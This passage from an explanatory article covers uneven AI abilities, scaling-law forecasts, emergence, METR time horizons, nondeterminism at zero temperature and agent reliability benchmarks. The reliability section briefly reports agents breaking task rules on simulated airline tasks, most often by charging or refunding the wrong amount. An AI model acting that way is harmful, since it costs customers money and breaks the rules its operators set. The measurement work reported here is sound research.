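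Later models have done better on some puzzles than on others. Block stacking was one of Apple's four puzzles, and in the planning experiment GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, solved 21 of 45 such problems in ordinary wording. These problems were hard for a conventional program too, as LAMA solved only 28. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Such scores can depend heavily on the set-up. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. These puzzles test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, which is a different skill from making 32,767 correct moves in a row. The scores therefore aren't direct evidence on Apple's question, but they do make it hard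 to maintain that reasoning models can only repeat familiar solutions.

### Does the unevenness shrink?

People who expect jaggedness to fade can point to the clocks, where the gap between the best model and people shrank by two-thirds in a year. They can also point to ARC-AGI-3 and to the Gemini example, in which the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, still found areas where it was well behind people. But he wrote that its jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. If he is right, the remaining gaps may be less embarrassing and harder to notice.

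Morris and colleagues, by contrast, call jaggedness a structural property of how developers currently build and scale models. They expect it to last, though they concede that it could turn out to be a passing phase. The research they cite for this is indirect, covering emergent abilities and blind spots that other researchers found in neural networks in 2013. Neither line of work tracked jaggedness across model generations, and in the paper's only comparison of that kind, jaggedness decreased.

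The way people choose tests distorts the evidence in both directions. A published benchmark gives developers a target, so the most closely watched gaps may close fastest. The clock-reading experiments suggest that speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges should cause the same trouble as clocks, but a better ClockBench score may or may not carry over to them. Meanwhile, researchers who want to expose weaknesses look for tasks that current models fail, so new examples of silly mistakes will keep appearing even if such mistakes are becoming rarer overall. It would help to test every new generation on a fixed, broad set of tasks with human scores for each. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) at least tries to measure the reliability floor of models rather than their peaks.

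The economist Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that unevenness will persist. The paper compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and between them it has to guess from the nearest ones, so long spans are risky. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore run into a model's weak spots more often than a simple average over the spans would suggest.

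If a larger model has twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans, which are still four times the length of the short ones, so in relative terms the bridge is as uneven as before. This assumes that extra training adds pylons everywhere in proportion. A developer who added pylons only in the long spans would make the bridge more even, which is roughly what seems to have happened with clocks.

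The two camps may also be measuring different things. A walker who can safely cross spans of up to 6 metres had to avoid most or all of the first bridge, but can cross all of the second. A walker whose limit is 3 metres is still in danger for 80% of the second bridge.

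## Scaling studies: can an ability be forecast before a model is trained?

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand which of their current model's weaknesses the new one won't have. They can forecast fairly well how accurately a new model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its *loss*. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The model that gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for" has a loss of 0.82 on that token. If it had given "all" a probability of 0.90, the loss would be 0.11. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

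A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. In Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most widely used form gives the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers train a series of small models, choose the five constants that best fit the results, and then plug in the $N$ and $D$ of the model they are planning. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink steadily as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 19%.

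Even this kind of forecast requires care. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, gave different estimates of how much data a larger model needs, and developers who followed the first trained their models on too little. Lourie and colleagues found that small models follow a scaling law only if researchers tune the training settings very thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

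Even a correct forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict its ability at most tasks, because the loss is an average over every kind of token. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them are the results of sums. If the model's probability for those ten rises from 10% to 90%, it has gone from nearly useless at arithmetic to fairly good. But its average loss falls by only 0.022, or about 1% if the loss started at 2. A small improvement in spelling or punctuation could lower the loss just as much.

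The training data matter too. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and sources of text, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. When the data stay the same, loss is much more closely linked to ability. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss then have the same abilities, although people may not know in advance what those abilities are.

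### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but can't be predicted from the results of smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden improvements were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the answers.

Their argument depends on the same arithmetic as the long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the test counts it as right only if all ten are right, and the model's chance of getting a token right is the same each time:

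| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If five models of increasing size had these accuracies, their per-token performance would appear to improve gradually. On a test of 200 whole answers, the first model would probably score zero, and the last three would seem to have acquired an ability that the first one lacked. A researcher who counted correct tokens instead would anticipate the improvement.

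The arithmetic explains why a score can jump when nothing sudden happens in the model. But someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits, so the jump matters to that user. A smoother metric doesn't make it much easier to forecast whether the whole number will be right. If a researcher predicts 95% accuracy per token, give or take three points, accuracy on the whole ten-token answer could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

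Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no threshold. Models trained in the same way still fell into two groups, one that performed well and one that performed badly, with few in between.

### Luck in training

A model starts training with random numbers in its network and sees the training examples in random order. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much the result depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, only some of the models could add the longer numbers, even though they differed only in their random start. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually,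 but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how a gradual trend can look sudden. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of acquiring some ability in training, a medium one 60% and a large one 95%. A developer that trains one of each could see any of the following:

| Small | Medium | Large | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 40% |
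| fails | fails | succeeds | 27% |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 17% |
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 11% |
| either | either | fails | 5% |

All five rows have the same underlying odds, but in the second row the ability seems to need a large model, and in the fourth it appears, disappears and comes back.

The addition experiment also showed a real threshold. Models with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were. When the researchers fixed the width and added layers, the first successes came at three layers. But the smallest size at which any model succeeded was well below the size at which most did, so a single run at each size would give a misleading idea of the minimum.

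Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced some of its upper parts with random numbers and retrained it on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU text. When 5% of the text came from MMLU, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The successful models had mainly learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the study is better evidence about the role of chance in training than about the emergence of deep knowledge.

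*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside the network. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random starts. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some never did, and the others learned at very different points in training.

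The ability appeared at the same time as a change in *attention*, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head linked each token to the one before it, and another attended to the place in the earlier sequence to copy from.

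To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last snapshot without the ability and replaced the patterns in up to 16 of its attention heads with those from the next snapshot. This recovered most of the difference in performance between the two snapshots, so the earlier one already had nearly everything else required for the ability.

A second experiment helps explain why such learning is sudden. Small transformers were given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 new ones, each of which depended on whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer. A nearly correct attention pattern therefore barely lowers the loss, which stays flat for a long time before it drops. When the researchers steered the attention towards the right bits, the models learned the task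 smoothly and almost at once.

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the dispute about metrics misses the point. In his view, abilities arise from the cooperation of many simple parts in a highly sensitive system, as in other complex natural phenomena, and can't be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as a new random start. The Pythia experiments support his claim about cooperation, since no single head was enough. They also show that researchers can sometimes trace an ability to identifiable parts, at least after it has appeared.

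All of these models are tiny by commercial standards. In the experiments, luck mattered less as models grew, but a larger model may again be near the threshold for harder abilities. Nobody outside the leading companies can check this, and the companies probably don't often train their largest models twice.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common irregular behaviour is. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling, and plotted each task's score against the loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. They sorted the other 28 into five classes:

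- *inverse*: the score gets worse as the loss improves;
- *nonmonotonic*: the score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling;
- *noisy*: the score improves, but very unevenly;
- *trendless*: the score shows no clear relation to the loss;
- *breakthrough*: the score stays low and then climbs steeply.

A task's class can depend on how researchers run the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On a set of questions about conversations, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured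 it on computer code.

The 39% figure describes those tasks and models and may not hold for others. Some of the irregularity may also be an artefact. One reading task showed no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable, and they advise confirming that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

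### Forecasting methods and their errors

The usual method has two stages. The first uses a scaling law to predict the new model's loss. The second uses a curve, fitted to earlier models, to turn that loss into a score on the task. A common choice is the logistic curve, which starts at the guessing level, rises and levels off:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy from guessing, $a$ is the most a model can gain over $b$, $L_0$ is the loss at which the model has gained half of $a$, and $k$, which is negative, sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

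*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests the second stage on 66 tasks, using training runs that were not used for fitting. The researchers gave the logistic curve the true loss, so the test measured only the curve's own errors, which averaged 3.56 percentage points. Their alternative, a small neural network that receives the task scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, had an average error of 1.99 points.

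These errors sound small, but the scores of the models in the test don't vary much. It helps to compare them with a method that ignores the model and always predicts the average score for the task:

| Task | Always predict the average | Logistic curve | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 3.9 points | 3.6 | 2.0 |
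| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 points | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the logistic curve was barely more accurate than the crude method. The neural network was clearly better, though less so on BoolQ. On models with a different design or different training data, the logistic curve's errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, while the neural network still did better than every alternative. The network correctly predicted which of two planned models would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic curve. Because it needs data from the first fifth of the training run, it can help a developer decide whether to continue training a model, but not whether to start.

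Ge and colleagues kept the two stages but gave more weight to the tokens that matter for a given ability. They fitted their method to smaller models and predicted the scores of larger ones in the same families with a mean squared error of around 0.001, which is a typical error of about three percentage points.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast how well the best models built with a given amount of pre-training compute will score after developers have finished improving them. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six tests and estimated, for each level of compute, a boundary that 98% of models should score below. For a model pre-trained with $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, enough to train 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions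 and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

The researchers then checked boundaries fitted to earlier models against later ones. On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This measures how many models fell below the boundary, not how closely it predicted their scores. Even a two-point difference can matter, because if only 96% of models fall below the boundary, twice as many as expected have beaten it. A developer also can't use the boundary to predict what its own model will score. And the researchers tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so their result shows that the boundary is fairly stable over time but doesn't address the harder problem of predicting how a model larger than any before it will perform.

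### What pre-training compute leaves out

Mathematics was the main exception. Later models kept scoring above the boundary that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to earlier ones, so the same amount of pre-training produced better results, probably because developers were getting better at the training that follows it. Base models already scored close to the boundary on a test of specialist knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, where later training had much more room to raise scores.

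DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an extreme case, because reinforcement learning alone multiplied its AIME score by five. Any forecast based only on the base model's pre-training compute would have been the same before and after that training.

Test-time compute causes a similar problem after training. OpenAI's o1, for example, did much better on the same exam when it could make many attempts at each problem. A forecast of a model's score therefore has to specify how much computation the model may use to answer, and a developer may not know in advance how much customers will pay for. Forecasters could fit separate scaling laws for reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but both interact with pretraining and with each other, and developers keep changing their methods for both.

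### Time horizons

Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Suppose each of a hundred tasks flips from failure to success at a different model size. The average score then rises one percentage point at a time, although no single task's score rises gradually. Hu and colleagues describe how real models' average scores follow smooth curves while their scores on individual tasks improve, level off or get worse.

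The best-known average of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the human time at which the curve falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon as the time at which it falls to 80%. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

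The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Together they imply that $k$ is about 0.81, from which the rest of the curve follows:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
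|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The first row comes only from the formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. The table still shows how much a model's time horizon depends on the required success rate. Someone who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time can only give it tasks less than a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

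*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. So growth that is steady on average can still surprise people who follow it closely. It is hard to tell how large the surprise was, though, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

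The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more for long horizons. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler concludes that the doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

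Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

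In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

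A horizon is also little help in predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task, even within software. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the right comparison is a new hire who lacks an experienced colleague's background.

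Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between such tasks and real work is enormous. He converted another index of ability into METR's terms and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, a figure METR never measured. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 177 times the one in Google's, which would make those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are rough, because the 26.7 hours is an estimate and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness. But they are large enough that a business can't assume a benchmark horizon applies to its own work.

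## Repeated-run tests: how much answers vary

On many of METR's tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The obvious cause is sampling, the random draw of each token, but a model's answers usually vary between runs even when the random draws are switched off.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains this with a simplified format that keeps only three digits. In that format, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238,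 which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying order of addition to how servers group their work. A server processes requests from several customers together, as a batch. Each core of the graphics chip can do complete sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and add up the pieces at the end. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people assume instead that the order varies because the cores work in parallel and finish unpredictably, but when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

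Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs in which a model had written the same text up to that point. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and wrote "have". Each run then continued from a different text.

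Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and thinking off. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so much of this variation may be harmless to users, because it changes the wording of an answer but not whether it is right.

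Yuan and colleagues measured how often it does. They ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12, in percentage points, for the 16-bit number format that most developers use and for a 32-bit format that rounds much less:

| Model | 2024 AIME, 16-bit | 2024 AIME, 32-bit | 500 mathematics problems, 16-bit | 500 mathematics problems, 32-bit |
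|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. The Qwen reasoning model's score varied about that much with random sampling turned off. On 500 problems, the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, although individual answers may have changed just as often.

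Rounding affects reasoning models more because they write more. Suppose it changes one token in 5,000. A 500-token answer then has about a 10% chance of diverging, and a 20,000-token chain of thought has about a 98% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models. Across the 12 set-ups, the length of the Qwen reasoning model's answers to a given AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for the ordinary Qwen model.

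Developers can remove this variation if they accept slower responses. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two remedies that people often confuse. Fixing the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random draws, makes the draws repeatable but does not remove differences caused by rounding. Removing those differences requires server software whose results don't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with this software. Yuan and colleagues instead store the model in 16 bits and do the arithmetic in 32. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which checks and redoes parts of the output only for requests that need exact repeatability, so it adds little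 work for other requests. The paper calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering problem*".

This makes no practical difference to most customers, because most of the newest reasoning models don't let them set the temperature. Exact repeatability would also be less useful than it sounds, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time and might still answer differently if the customer rephrased the question.

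### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, tests models on repeated and slightly altered questions. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures, in 136 families. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original prompt and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

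DeepMind tested 18 models. The scores of the top five depend heavily on what counts as success:

| Standard | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Average over single answers (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Success in at least one of several attempts (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Every run of every variant right (family pass^4) | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest standard, at 92.4%. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores on that standard went as low as 18.6%, although every model scored at least 98.5% when only one success was required.

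The top models' mistakes are concentrated in a minority of families. To complete a family, a model must answer four prompts correctly in each of four runs, or 16 times in all. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would complete only 61% of families, but the top models averaged 85.8%. All of a model's wrong answers must fall in the other 14% or so, so if 3% of its answers are wrong overall, about 21% of its answers in those families are wrong. A top model therefore still answers questions in those families correctly about four times out of five, and someone who tried such a question once would probably conclude that the model can answer it.

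Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from wrong facts.

DeepMind chose questions that models had failed, so these scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. It tried each candidate prompt four times on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and dropped it if all five models were right every time. The remaining prompts also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd from a leading model. If 950 of 1,000 easy questions never caused failures and were dropped, a model that failed 7.6% of the other 50 would have failed fewer than four of the original 1,000. The selection also makes it harder to compare models. If any of the five models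 used to choose the prompts was also tested, it faced questions chosen partly for its own mistakes.

The gap between the standards is still evidence of unreliability, however the questions were selected, because a model that gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next cannot answer it reliably.

### Four kinds of reliability

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and its runs can diverge at any of them. At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure how dependable agents are, separately from how often they succeed. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

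| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing every time? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Reword the instructions, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm |

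The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their two benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to zero where they could and left reasoning models at their default settings.

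Consistency has several parts, and the most important is whether repeated runs have the same outcome. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, then over $T$ tasks

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

The formula is a rescaled variance. Outcomes that are either success or failure have a variance of $p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. At a success rate of 90%, the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, which is lower than most people would expect.

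Unlike pass@1, this measure distinguishes an agent that may fail at any task from one that always fails at the same tasks. If both succeed on 90% of runs, the first scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

Five runs are too few to measure this accurately for a single task, and the errors tend to make agents look more consistent than they are. Only three scores are possible:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
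|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Over five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of the correct score of 0, because it can't succeed on exactly half of the runs and will occasionally succeed or fail on all of them. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would average 0.71 instead of 0.64.

### Small gains in two years

Even so, outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months, while the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and no company was clearly ahead. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations.

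Part of the slow progress may come from how the score is calculated. If an old agent never solves a certain task and a new one solves it on 80% of runs, the new agent is better, but outcome consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The score returns to 1 only when the agent solves the task every time. An agent that is learning to do harder tasks will usually have many that it solves only sometimes, so its consistency may not rise as it improves. This may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but a small model could also score well by failing the same tasks every time.

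An agent that is almost always right has to be consistent too. With an average success rate of 99%, it can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed. At an average of 80%, though, the score could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to consistency until agents rarely fail.

Across runs of the same task, the agents tended to use similar kinds of action but in a different order. This would be a problem for an auditor checking that an agent follows a set procedure, even if every run ended well. The amount of computation, and therefore the cost, also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. For most models, computation varied more on harder tasks.

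The results for robustness were uneven. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, though the researchers tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in real use. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases for each task, so "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse on these, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvements.

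The robustness score is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original instructions, with a maximum of 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. But if paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, its accuracy doesn't change, so its score is 1. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a customer's request will get the same result when it is worded differently.

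### Confidence as a warning

An agent that fails unpredictably is easier to use if it can indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used two measures of this ability. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how consistently an agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. The researchers measured it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

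An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, two agents might each succeed on 80% of their tasks. The first states 80% confidence every time. The second states 60% confidence whenever it has succeeded and 50% whenever it has failed.

| | Steady agent | Timid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 is best) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
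| Combined score (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The steady agent's figure is accurate on average but doesn't show which tasks went wrong. The timid agent badly understates its abilities, but a company could catch all its failures by sending every task with a confidence below 55% to a person. The paper's combined score for overall predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). This score is almost the same for both agents, so anyone who plans to rely on confidence should look at the two separate measures.

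The newer models were noticeably better calibrated, with Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. On GAIA, both calibration and discrimination were also slightly worse for harder tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

A wrong answer key can make a good agent look overconfident, because a confident correct answer is scored as a confident failure. When the researchers used only the 26 sound airline tasks instead of all 50, predictability improved more than any other dimension. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

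The paper keeps safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Its own safety score has a similar problem. The score is 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity, with a minor violation counting as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The separate counts are more informative. The newest models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

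Rabanser and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step), and another might give different results. The language model that judged safety can be wrong. They also set the temperature to zero where possible, so they may have overestimated how reliable the agents would be at the settings that make them most accurate.

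### Consistent mistakes and random ones

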